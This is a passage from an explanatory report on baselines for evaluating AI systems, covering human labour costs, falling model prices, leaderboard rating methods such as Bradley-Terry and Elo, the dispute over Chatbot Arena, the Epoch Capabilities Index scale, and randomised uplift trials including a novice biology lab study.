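| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o has by far the best ratio of human cost to model price, but it is the only model that loses money once somebody has to check its work. To break even with a single attempt, a model has to win about 24% of the time, which is the cost of the attempt and review divided by the human cost. A model's price matters little compared with its win rate. Making GPT-5 free would save 76 cents a task, while raising its win rate by ten percentage points would save $36. Even a free model that won every time would cost $86 a task in review, so it could cut the human cost by a factor of about four at most.

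The win rate is a demanding measure because the model has to beat professionals, who averaged 14 years of experience. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the human version. If a buyer accepted everything except the bad and catastrophic work, the expected cost would fall from $307 to about $150.

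The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. About 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, or roughly 2% of all tasks. If reviewers missed all of them, an average loss of about $3,000 each would cancel the $54 saving. Patwardhan and colleagues also count no cost for reviewing the professional's own work or for redoing it when it is poor, and including those costs would increase the saving.

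The repeated-attempts column could be too harsh on models or too lenient. Patwardhan and colleagues think it is too harsh, since people improve their instructions after seeing a failure. But a model is also more likely to fail a task it has already failed than an average task. All these figures come from OpenAI models released by August 2025. A later model that won 80% of the time would lower the single-attempt cost to about $159.

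### Autoflation

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies the minimum-cost baseline to a whole collection of projects. The benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animination and data analysis. The professionals who did the projects reported what each had cost, for a total of $143,991. For each project, three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the human's.

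"Autoflation" is the percentage fall in the cost of the bundle when the cheapest acceptable method does each project:

autoflation = 1 − (total of the lowest acceptable costs) ÷ (total of the human costs)

If no AI system produces acceptable work for less than the human price, the project's cost stays at the human price. Suppose a bundle has ten projects that each cost $100, and an AI system can do three of them for $20 each. The bundle then costs $760, so autoflation is 24%. A newer system that does the same three for $15 each raises autoflation only to 25.5%, but if it can also do a fourth project for $15, autoflation reaches 34%, because it replaces another $100 of human work.

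In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper ones. Mazeika and colleagues describe autoflation as close to the floor. Their figures imply that all the agents together could have cut the bill by at most 4.6%, assuming that AI work was free and no two agents completed the same project. The newest models in the test were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these results are little evidence of what agents could do a year later.

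Autoflation overstates what a client would save, because it picks the cheapest successful method after the evaluators have seen all the results. A client doesn't know in advance which agent will succeed, and has to pay for failed attempts and for checking the work. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, but they could compare it with a finished human version, which a client would not have.

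The human prices are also fixed. Most date from the previous five years, and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust them for inflation, so the bundle would probably cost more at current prices. But freelancers who use AI themselves may start to charge less, which would lower the real baseline without changing the published measure.

### Whose wages

GDPval's $361 for 404 minutes is about $54 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues used the median American wage for each occupation, as Mercor did for its accountants, and they note that professionals this experienced probably cost more. Projects in the Remote Labor Index average $633 and 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour. The gap reflects both the different kinds of work in the two benchmarks and the difference between an American salary and a freelancer's price on an online market.

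Wages can determine whether the model is worth using. A freelancer paid $22 an hour would cost about $147 for the average GDPval task. If an American professional still had to review the model's work for $86, a single attempt with GPT-5 would cost about $176 in total, so hiring the freelancer would be cheaper. If the freelancer's work needed the same review, the two options would cost almost the same, at about $229 with GPT-5 and $233 without it.

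Some designers try to avoid relying on wages by using market prices. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, records a price for each task alongside the human labour time. It uses an actual price where one exists and otherwise averages three experts' estimates. A price reflects what buyers will pay, which may be well above the cost of the labour if the task is urgent or important. But the experts base their estimates partly on typical pay, so the estimated prices still depend partly on wages.

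### A general-purpose agent connected to the firm's tools

For many tasks, the cheapest adequate alternative to a new AI product is another AI product that the firm already pays for. Benn Stancil's newsletter post *WAC* (2026), short for "wins above Claude", proposes judging AI products by how much more they are worth than a general-purpose agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, connected to the firm's own tools. A company that sells a data-analysis agent, for example, competes with Codex connected to the customer's messages and databases.

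Stancil came to this view after helping to build a benchmark for data analysis in 2025. He found that people wanted to know whether a product could beat a system they had put together themselves over the previous two weeks, and did not care which model scored highest on the benchmark. This is only one man's experience, but that comparison is a sensible way to choose a product.

He concedes that a general-purpose agent's usefulness depends on the firm's files, software and habits, which are almost by definition impossible to standardise. GDPval offers some evidence that context matters. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5's results got worse.

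Suppose a specialist product completes 75 of 100 typical tasks at each of two firms. A general-purpose agent completes 70 at the firm with tidy, well-labelled records and 40 at the firm with messy ones. The product therefore completes 5 more tasks than the agent at the first firm and 35 more at the second, and the average gain of 20 is wrong for both. Baseball analysts can publish a single replacement level for the whole league because every team plays under the same rules.

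Firms can still standardise the procedure, even if they can't share a number. Stancil points to the software company Linear, which hires people only after a paid trial of two to five days on a real project. A firm could test software in a similar way by giving the product and the general-purpose agent the same access and the same 50 tasks it has already finished, then asking staff to grade the results without knowing which is which. Grading the 100 results would cost $8,600 at GDPval's review cost. A trial of that size could detect a gap of 35 percentage points but not one of 5. Small firms may therefore have to rely on vendors' results, which would be more useful if vendors described the files and tools the general-purpose agent had.

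Setting up the general-purpose agent also costs about $4,300 if it takes a professional two weeks at $54 an hour. That adds $4.30 per task over 1,000 tasks but $215 per task over 20, so a firm with little work of a given kind may be better off buying the finished product. Stancil's proposal works well for a purchase, where the buyer knows all these things, but badly for a public leaderboard. Any result also needs a date, because general-purpose agents keep changing. Stancil cites a website that counted 62 new models in 126 days.

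### How fast the baseline falls

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and models differ in how many tokens they use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They estimated that, among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. This range covers tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The software estimate is the weakest because it rests on only 21 prices.

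The price also fell faster for some scores than for others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of 1.7. The required score therefore determines both the baseline's starting price and how fast that price falls.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) studied the whole market and found a much slower decline. It combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, and estimated that the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Individual models' prices fell by only 7% a year. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and the improvement comes from new models that offer more capability at a similar price. An evaluator who keeps last year's model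 as the baseline and only updates its price will miss most of the change.

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a much faster fall, by a factor of 13 a year. According to Zhu, this estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance across models and settings.

| Estimate | Period | Yearly fall in price | Cost of a $20 task a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, all models, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times | $12 |
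| Zhu, cheapest model above the January 2025 median | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6 times | $13 |
| Zhu, cheapest model above the top-quarter mark of January 2025 | January 2025 to July 2026 | 2.3 times | $9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, given benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times | $2 to $4 |
| Epoch AI, cheapest way to a given performance | Since 2023 | 13 times | $1.50 |

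For Zhu's estimates, the last column holds the task's token count constant. The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Epoch AI are closer to the minimum-cost baseline, because they include token use and follow the cheapest options. But much of their data comes from earlier years, and Zhu finds no fall between January and July 2026. Half of the fall in Zhu's main estimate came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. A yearly average is therefore a poor guide to any particular year.

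Zhu could not tell whether the price of a completed task rose or fell, because two of the three estimates show a rise, one shows a fall, and all three are too uncertain. Token use matters because a task costs 20% more if tokens become 40% cheaper but the model uses twice as many. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The revised paper therefore withdraws the per-task result in its first version. Zhu's results don't contradict Epoch AI's estimate, since Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest at some level of performance.

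Benchmark scores may also be an unreliable measure of quality. When Zhu left out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated fall shrank from 40% to 29% a year, with a range that includes no fall. If newer models score well partly because they have seen the questions, a cheap model with the same score as last year's model may not do the same work as well.

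While a given level of performance gets cheaper, the best available performance gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this cost will be a lasting burden, because recent training methods improve models mainly by having them write longer answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level soon falls. Both can be right, and which matters more depends on whether the quality a buyer needs stays fixed or rises with the best models.

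Evaluators can also fix the budget and measure what models can do within it. Gundlach and colleagues find that, at a constant cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved at only about half the usual rate. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. It estimates the longest task that a model can complete at least half the time for no more than a set fraction of the human cost, ranging from 1/4 to 1/32. It estimates the chance of success and the chance of staying within the cost limit separately, because longer tasks are harder for models but more often fall within the limit.

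Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help push prices down. Companies that host the same model compete, so none can charge much more than the model costs to run. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work that puts these models a few months to a year behind the best closed models, which only their developers can supply. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models that run on consumer hardware match the performance of leading models within a year. In November 2025, open-weight models were the cheapest choice for most low and middling scores on GPQA Diamond, while closed models were the cheapest for most top scores.

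A closed model's price advantage over people can last for years, but its advantage over other AI systems may last only until an open-weight model catches up. In the formula used by Erol and colleagues, the baseline can never rise because models are never removed from the pool. In practice, a company can withdraw a closed model or raise its price, whereas an open-weight model remains available to anyone who has kept a copy. A firm that is about to sign a two-year contract at $15 a task because its current system costs $20 should therefore consider what the same work is likely to cost with an open-weight model in the second year.

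## Other models as the baseline

A firm that already uses an AI system will usually compare a new model with the one it has. Developers also compare a new release with its predecessor when they announce it, and public leaderboards compare hundreds of models with one another. A model is a convenient baseline because evaluators can run it at any time without recruiting human participants. But companies withdraw old models, better ones appear every few weeks, and which of two models ranks higher can depend on which third model they are both compared with.

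### Comparison with the previous release

A difference in score between two releases reflects the models themselves only if evaluators use the same tasks, prompts, tools, effort setting (how long the model may work on an answer) and software connecting the model to its tools. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much that software alone can matter. A developer who gave better software only to the newer release could easily mistake the software's effect for progress in the model.

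Reusing old scores saves evaluators from retesting older models, but it can make comparisons less precise. When Epoch AI compared the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, it added scores from release announcements and leaderboards to its own data. It also used different benchmarks for each period, based on which ones mattered at the time. The comparison can show that both improvements were large, but not that one was, say, 20% larger than the other.

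Prompts are harder to hold constant, because the same words can suit one model better than another. If engineers have spent two years refining a prompt for the old model, reusing it shows what happens when a firm swaps the model and changes nothing else. Putting similar effort into a new prompt for each model shows what each can do. Either comparison is reasonable if the report states which one it used.

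Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a model replacement at Verint, which sells customer service software, in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. Verint's question-answering system handles about 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching withdrawal. They write that a model's withdrawal happens roughly every 12 months and affects every product built on it. They gave the candidate replacements the same questions as Haiku and estimated the gain in each one's accuracy compared with Haiku's, in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

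| Candidate | Company's own questions | HotpotQA, a public test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Unavailable in some regions |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | +7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) | Too slow |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Chosen as the main replacement |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | Rejected on correctness |
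| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) | Rejected on correctness |

An AI grader marked the answers, and its mistakes shrink the differences between models. On the company's own questions it accepted about 90% of the correct answers but also about 38% of the wrong ones. If *c* is the share of answers that are really correct, the grader reports roughly

0.905 × *c* + 0.375 × (1 − *c*)

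so a true gap of 10 points shows up as only 5.3. Casey and colleagues measured the grader's error rates against human judgements and corrected for them. They suggest reusing those judgements for later models. That is safe only if the grader makes the same mistakes with the later models' answers, and a model that writes more convincing wrong answers would look better than it is.

The firm needed a replacement that was no worse than Haiku, but it applied a stricter criterion. Casey and colleagues rejected Gemma, whose estimates were slightly above Haiku's on both sets, because the intervals for the difference included negative values. With a few hundred questions, that rule can exclude adequate models. They could instead have decided in advance how large a drop they would tolerate and rejected any model whose interval included a larger one. With a limit of 3 points, Gemma would pass on HotpotQA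 but fail on the company's questions, though it might have passed there too if the set had been larger.

The candidates did well with the old prompt, which was written for Haiku, although Qwen3-32B needed some examples of the required output format. When Casey and colleagues tried to adapt the prompt for another candidate, Nova 2 Lite, no version was clearly better on both sets. The version from Amazon's automatic tool lowered correctness on HotpotQA by about 3 points.

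After a company withdraws a model, evaluators can no longer run it, but they can still use the answers they saved. They can mark those answers again with a better grader, or have a judge compare them with a new model's answers. They can't find out how the old model would have handled a new question, a new tool or a longer time limit. Evaluators who plan to change a test should therefore run the old model on the new version before the shutdown, which also lets them join the two series of results later.

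### How long a model stays the best

Evaluators who use the best available model as a baseline have to replace it often. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If an evaluation takes three months to run and publish, its baseline will therefore probably no longer be the leading model when the results appear.

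Some of those changes are too small to show which model is ahead. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The two models swapped places twice in Epoch AI's later tables.

| Edition of the index | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 161 | 160 |
| July 2026 | 161.00 | 161.29 |
| September 2026 | 162.48 | 161.71 |

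In the September edition, the 90% interval for each model is about six points wide, so a gap of less than one point is weak evidence of which is better. A count of leaders depends on such gaps. Claude Fable 5 would never have led under the July figures. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using several leading models as the baseline instead of whichever is ahead that week.

### From wins to ratings

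Many tasks, such as writing a polite refusal, have no answer key. Evaluators therefore show a judge two models' answers and ask which is better. The judge may be a person, as on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where visitors vote on answers without knowing which models wrote them. The judge may also be another AI model, which is cheaper.

To turn wins into ratings, most leaderboards use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model *i* a strength *s*ᵢ, and

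P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ ÷ (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

A model with twice its opponent's strength should win two times out of three. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess, where the rating *R* is 400 × log₁₀(*s*) plus a constant. If *i* beats *j* in a share *p* of comparisons, the gap in their ratings is

*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ = 400 × log₁₀(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

| Share of comparisons won | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
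|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | 0 | 70 | 191 | 382 | 798 |

If model A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A is rated about 70 points above B and 141 above C. The odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them directly. When the results cover every pair but aren't perfectly consistent, a computer finds the ratings at which each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

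### Win rates against one reference model

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks with AI judges, save money by comparing each model only with a reference model. Each benchmark has a fixed set of prompts, and a model's score is its win rate against the reference. For 20 models, including the reference, this takes 19 pairings, while comparing every pair would take 190. Each new model adds one more pairing.

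A reference model stops being useful when most models beat it easily. Against an equally good opponent, an improvement of 70 rating points raises a model's win rate from 50% to 60%, which is 50 more wins in 500 prompts. Against an opponent that the model already beats 98% of the time, the same improvement raises the win rate to 98.7%, or about three more wins, a difference that chance could easily hide.

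AlpacaEval began with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as its reference. GPT-4 beat it about 95% of the time, which left better models little room to show an advantage. Version 2 switched to GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger reference closer to the best models of the day, and the published win rate for the same GPT-4 model fell to about 24%. Version 2 also changed the judge, so the new reference may not explain the whole drop. Arena-Hard started in 2024 with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as its reference. A year later it moved to OpenAI's o3-mini for most of its prompts, because the old reference also left strong new models little room to show an advantage.

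### How the reference affects the ranking

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the choice of reference model affects rankings. They took answers from 20 models to AlpacaEval's prompts and had GPT-4 Turbo judge every pair. Because AI judges can favour an answer for its position, they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then ranked the models 20 times, using a different one as the reference each time. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models kept their place between any two rankings.

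One cause is that the judge's preferences can be circular. On a single prompt, it may prefer A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. Xu and colleagues found such cycles on 4% to 8% of prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, most often when the three models were similar in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts, only slightly below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but increased the number of cycles.

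The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the prompts, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If the results were consistent, GPT-4 Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. On the rating scale, GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Claude 3 Opus is 131 points when calculated through GPT-4o and 164 points when calculated from their direct comparison.

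Rankings can depend on the reference model even when the judge is perfectly consistent, because models are good at different things. This can happen, for example, when half the prompts are about coding, half are about writing, and the judge always picks the better answer.

| | Quality on coding | Quality on writing | Win rate against X | Win rate against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
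| Model B | 6 | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| Reference X | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| Reference Y | 8 | 8 | – | – |

Model B looks far better than model A when both are compared with model X, but A looks better when the baseline is model Y. A direct comparison between A and B would give a tie, since A wins on coding and B wins on writing. Separate scores for coding and writing would fix this inconsistency, but a more reliable judge would not.

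Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin, in which every model is compared with every other and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the results into ratings. They compared each method's ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Their correlations can be converted into counts of the model pairs, out of 190, that each method ordered differently from the human ranking.

| Method | No correction for length | With correction for length |
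|---|---|---|
| One reference model | 35 | 17 |
| Round robin | 30 | 13 |

The round robin corrects four or five pairs, while adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers corrects 17 or 18, so a project with a fixed reference should adjust for length first. The number of rank changes also exaggerates the problem, because when two closely matched neighbours trade places, both count as having moved. Still, ten times as many pairings is a lot of extra work to correct four pairs, so Xu and colleagues also propose a smaller tournament. It matches each new model with opponents near its estimated level, much as chess tournaments do, and needs only about five opponents for a leaderboard of 20.

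### Substituting one model inside a team

Some AI systems are teams of agents, each with its own role, and the owner may want to know which agent matters most. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Agents That Matter* that the answer depends on what replaces the agent. They built teams from GPT-5.4 and measured how often the teams completed their tasks after each kind of change, averaged over combinations of other changes to the team.

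Removing the agent that coordinates the others lowered success by 16 to 34 percentage points. Replacing GPT-5.4 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in that role changed success by between −4 and +3 points. The system therefore needed a coordinator, but not GPT-5.4 specifically. Removal is the wrong baseline for someone choosing a model, because they would fill the role with another model rather than leave it empty.

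Lu and colleagues then tried five different substitutes in teams built from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on a set of planning tasks from the game Minecraft. Replacing the three most important agents with Llama-3.1-8B kept success near its original level, while replacing them with any of three Qwen3 models lowered it by 5 or 6 points. The largest Qwen3 model had four times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, so size did not reliably predict how well a substitute performed. The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, did almost nothing useful, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent.

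The order of importance also varied with the substitute, mainly among the least important agents. Some of that variation is probably noise, since agents with effects close to zero can easily swap ranks. The test also covers only one kind of task. Regardless of how those agents rank, an owner who wants to save money by moving one role to a cheaper model should measure importance with that model as the substitute.

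### Adding, removing and copying models

Bradley-Terry ratings have no natural zero, so a leaderboard needs a reference point. If the average rating is set at 1,000, three models might have ratings of 1,100, 1,000 and 900. Adding a fourth model rated 700 lowers the average to 925, and every rating has to rise by 75 points to restore it. The original models now have ratings of 1,175, 1,075 and 975, with the same gaps between them as before.

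The gaps stay the same if all the win rates, including the newcomer's, fit the formula exactly. In the earlier example, where A beat C 69% of the time, a leaderboard could drop any of the three models without changing the gap between the other two. Real win rates always include some luck, so small changes are normal. Larger changes occur when the win rates are inconsistent with one another.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 comparisons. Each model has won 100 of its 200 comparisons, so all three have the same rating. Removing C from the leaderboard leaves only the comparisons between A and B, which put A 70 points ahead, although neither model has changed. Removing A instead puts B 70 points ahead of C.

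Adding copies of a model has a similar effect. If a company enters a second model that behaves exactly like C, B gains another opponent it beats, and A gains another it loses to. The table assumes that every pair meets 100 times and that copies of C tie with each other.

| Copies of C on the leaderboard | B's lead over A |
|---|---|
| None | −70 |
| One | 0 |
| Two | +35 |
| Ten | +105 |

With ten copies, B is 105 points ahead of a model that beats it 60% of the time. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues described this weakness of Elo ratings in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), when researchers were mostly comparing game-playing programs. They proposed a different average, which weights opponents by how often a player with the best possible strategy would choose them. Copies then share a single weight, so adding more doesn't change the scores. The drawback for leaderboards is that if one model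 beats all the others, the best strategy is always to choose it, and every model's score again depends on a single reference model.

Near-copies are common because companies often release several versions of a model together, as OpenAI did with three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. Models that a company trains in similar ways are likely to share strengths and weaknesses. The distortion is probably much smaller in practice than in the table, since Xu and colleagues found no complete cycles among their 20 models. But they did find a discrepancy of 33 points among three of them, which could matter near the top of a leaderboard, where models are often only a few points apart.

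### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, argued that Chatbot Arena's rules favoured large companies. The site's operators let companies test unreleased models privately and choose which one to publish. Meta had tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Large companies also received more of the data from visitors' votes, which they could use to train models to do well on the site. The paper estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. It also criticised the site for retiring many models without announcing it, because retiring models can distort ratings when the kinds of prompts visitors submit are changing.

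The operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its simulation of private testing was flawed. They said that any company could submit models before release, and that running more tests than another company was not unfair. They also said that they published scores only for released models, so a company could not just report its highest score from testing. Llama 4 did not fit this defence well, because Meta had publicised the score of an experimental version that differed from the model people could download. The operators later changed their policy.

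How much private testing helps depends on whether the variants differ in quality. Suppose Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and luck had shifted their ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 such ratings is on average about two standard deviations too high, so picking the winner would have added about 20 points even though it was no better than the rest. That gain disappears if the operators rate the released model only on new votes, and fades as new votes come in if they also count the votes from the private test.

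Collecting new votes doesn't remove the advantage of choosing a variant whose style the site's visitors like. That variant wins more votes, though it may be no better at anything else. The operators are right that this isn't an error in the rating, which measures what visitors prefer. But Singh and colleagues argue convincingly that the comparison is unequal when one company can try 27 variants and another enters only one. A leaderboard could resolve much of this dispute by publishing how many variants each company tested.

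### How the Epoch Capabilities Index sets its scale

Epoch AI's index compares models without asking a judge to choose between them. It relies on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, which estimates an ability *C* for every model and a difficulty *D* for every benchmark. The predicted score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *a* shows how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This is close to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, it should score 50%. Two models that have never taken the same test can still have comparable scores, as long as other models connect their tests.

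The abilities have no natural units, so two reference models define the scale. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. Every other model's score follows from its position relative to those two:

index = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C* of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (*C* of GPT-5 − *C* of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

One point is therefore a twentieth of the estimated distance between the two reference models. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, or 70% of that distance, since September 2024.

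Scores change between editions because Epoch AI re-estimates every model's ability when it adds data. It tracks more benchmarks over time, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says seven of those added in July would count towards the index. If new results suggest that GPT-5 is slightly weaker than previously estimated, its score can't fall because it defines the scale, so other scores change instead.

OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in an earlier edition and 142.7 in the September 2026 table. A 3% reduction in the estimated distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be enough to cause that rise, even if the estimate for o1 stayed the same. The same reduction would raise a score of 162 to 163, because the effect grows with distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A new estimate of o1's ability could also explain the rise, and the published scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

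The change for o1 equals about ten days of progress at 14 points a year, but other models' scores have changed more. GPT-5.2 Pro had just over 152 in an early table from Epoch AI, 154.7 in July 2026 and 155.1 in September, a rise equal to more than two months of progress. Scores can also fall. Meta's Muse Spark dropped from 154.6 in July to 152.6 in September.

According to AIgazine, Epoch AI has also stopped scoring different settings of the same model separately and now takes the best result across all of them. The July table fits this description, since it gives Claude Opus 4.6 the same 155.55 whether or not the model reasons at length before answering. The index therefore measures each model at its best, and someone who runs a model at low effort to save money should expect weaker results.

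The choice of reference models also affects the stated uncertainty. In July, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.1 an interval of 147.2 to 156.2. By September the interval had narrowed to 148.6 to 150.8, although the score had barely changed. The July table included an interval for GPT-5, but the September table has none for either reference model. The newer intervals therefore seem to reflect uncertainty about a model's distance from the two references, which is easier to estimate for a model close to GPT-5 than for one far from both.

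A comparison of two models on the index should use scores from the same edition. Subtracting GPT-5.2 Pro's early score from Claude Fable 5's September score gives a gap of about 10 points, while using the September scores for both models gives 7.4. The extra points come from the revision of GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

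## Control groups that work without AI

Comparing models with one another shows which is better, but not how much difference any of them makes to the people who use it. Researchers measure that difference with randomised trials. They assign some participants at random to work with an AI system, while the rest, the control group, do the same work without it. Uplift is the difference between the groups' average results:

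uplift = average result with the AI system − average result of the control group

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to be luck comes from the AI system or from what participants expect of it. Expectations can matter because participants know whether they are using a chatbot.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute concentrates on help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for the improvement from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants. The word also suggests that AI helps people, although some trials find that AI makes them slower or less accurate.

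### What the control group stands for

The size of the uplift depends on which tools the control group may use. In this example, 50% of the people with a new AI system complete a task.

| What the control group may use | Control group's success rate | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 10% | 40 points |
| Internet search, with AI answers blocked | 30% | 20 points |
| The AI models people already use | 45% | 5 points |

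The 20-point figure is what AI adds to the ordinary web, and the 5-point figure is what the new system adds to existing AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes a definition that measures uplift against "status quo tools", with internet search as the example. In 2021, status quo tools and a web without AI were the same baseline. Since then, AI models have become status quo tools, and search engines show AI-written answers above their results, so a trial has to choose between those two baselines.

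In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. Some control groups had only basic internet search, while others could consult human experts or use other software. One interviewee gave the example of programmers, who had automatic code completion long before Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A trial of Copilot therefore measures what it adds to the older tools, and a reader who doesn't know what those tools were can easily misread the result.

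Participants can also break the rules. If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does, then

measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift

If the true uplift were 20 points and a quarter of the control group cheated by using AI, the measured uplift would fall to 15. Drug trials have less of this problem, because patients usually can't get an experimental drug elsewhere, whereas anyone with a phone can get a chatbot. Researchers can supply locked-down laptops, block websites, or offer an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Participants can also learn AI-based methods from colleagues, which blocking websites doesn't prevent.

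Even a control group that obeys every rule changes over time, and so does the group using AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot may get little from it in a trial, then do much better with the same model after six months of practice. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that people often confuse how much a model helps today's users with how much it will help once users are skilled. A trial measures only the effect on today's users unless its researchers recruit skilled users or train the participants. The later effect may matter more to people deciding whether to release a model.

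### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work relevant to biosecurity. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the control group of 76 had the internet with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to a group, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

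Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence of three tasks. Only 6.6% of the control group (5 people) and 5.2% of the AI group (4 people) did. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

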